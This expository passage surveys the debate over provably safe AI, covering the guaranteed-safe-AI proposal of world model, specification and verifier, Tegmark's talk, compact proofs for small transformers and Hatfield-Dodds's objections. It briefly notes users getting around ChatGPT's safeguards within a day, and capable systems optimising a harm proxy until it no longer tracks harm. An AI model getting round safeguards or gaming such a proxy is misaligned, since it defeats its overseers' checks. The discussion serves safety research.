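### The debate on provable safety

Some researchers want proofs to play a central role in AI safety. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose systems with three parts: a world model that describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the AI meets the specification within that model. They argue mainly that testing can miss serious failures. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Testing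 MNIST classifiers with attacks has the same problem, because some attacks miss the nearest counterexample.

Max Tegmark goes further in the talk *Provably Safe AI*, arguing that artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal. As a small demonstration, Tegmark describes turning a network that had learned to add into ordinary code, then proving that the code adds all numbers correctly. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proves lower bounds on accuracy directly for small transformers trained to find the largest of several numbers. Both tasks have a formula that defines the right answer, but nobody has such a formula for whether an image shows a 7.

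Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a widely used software-testing library, makes the opposing case in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He argues that even a model with a few billion parameters is far too large for verification tools, and that proofs about real numbers are irrelevant to programs that use floating-point numbers. The second objection is too strong for small networks, because a calculated margin can cover the rounding error.

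The most important objection is that a world model and a specification only move the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches reality closely enough. A commenter on a supporter's post, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, asks how anyone would specify that an AI must not exploit human psychology.

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge much of this difficulty. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. A measurable substitute for harm may also stop matching it once a capable system optimises for the substitute. They reply that other approaches to safety also rely on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes these explicit. They also suggest specifying the behaviour of the whole system, because a collision, for example, is easier to define than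 correct object recognition for every camera image.

Their near-term proposals aim to prove narrower properties, such as that a DNA synthesiser cannot make certain pathogens. Hatfield-Dodds criticises a more ambitious version, in which the machine must prove that a DNA sequence is safe for humans, because biology is far from able to support such a proof. Checking a sequence against a list of forbidden ones is much easier, but it would miss any dangerous sequence not on the list, just as the pixel box misses a digit shifted by one pixel.
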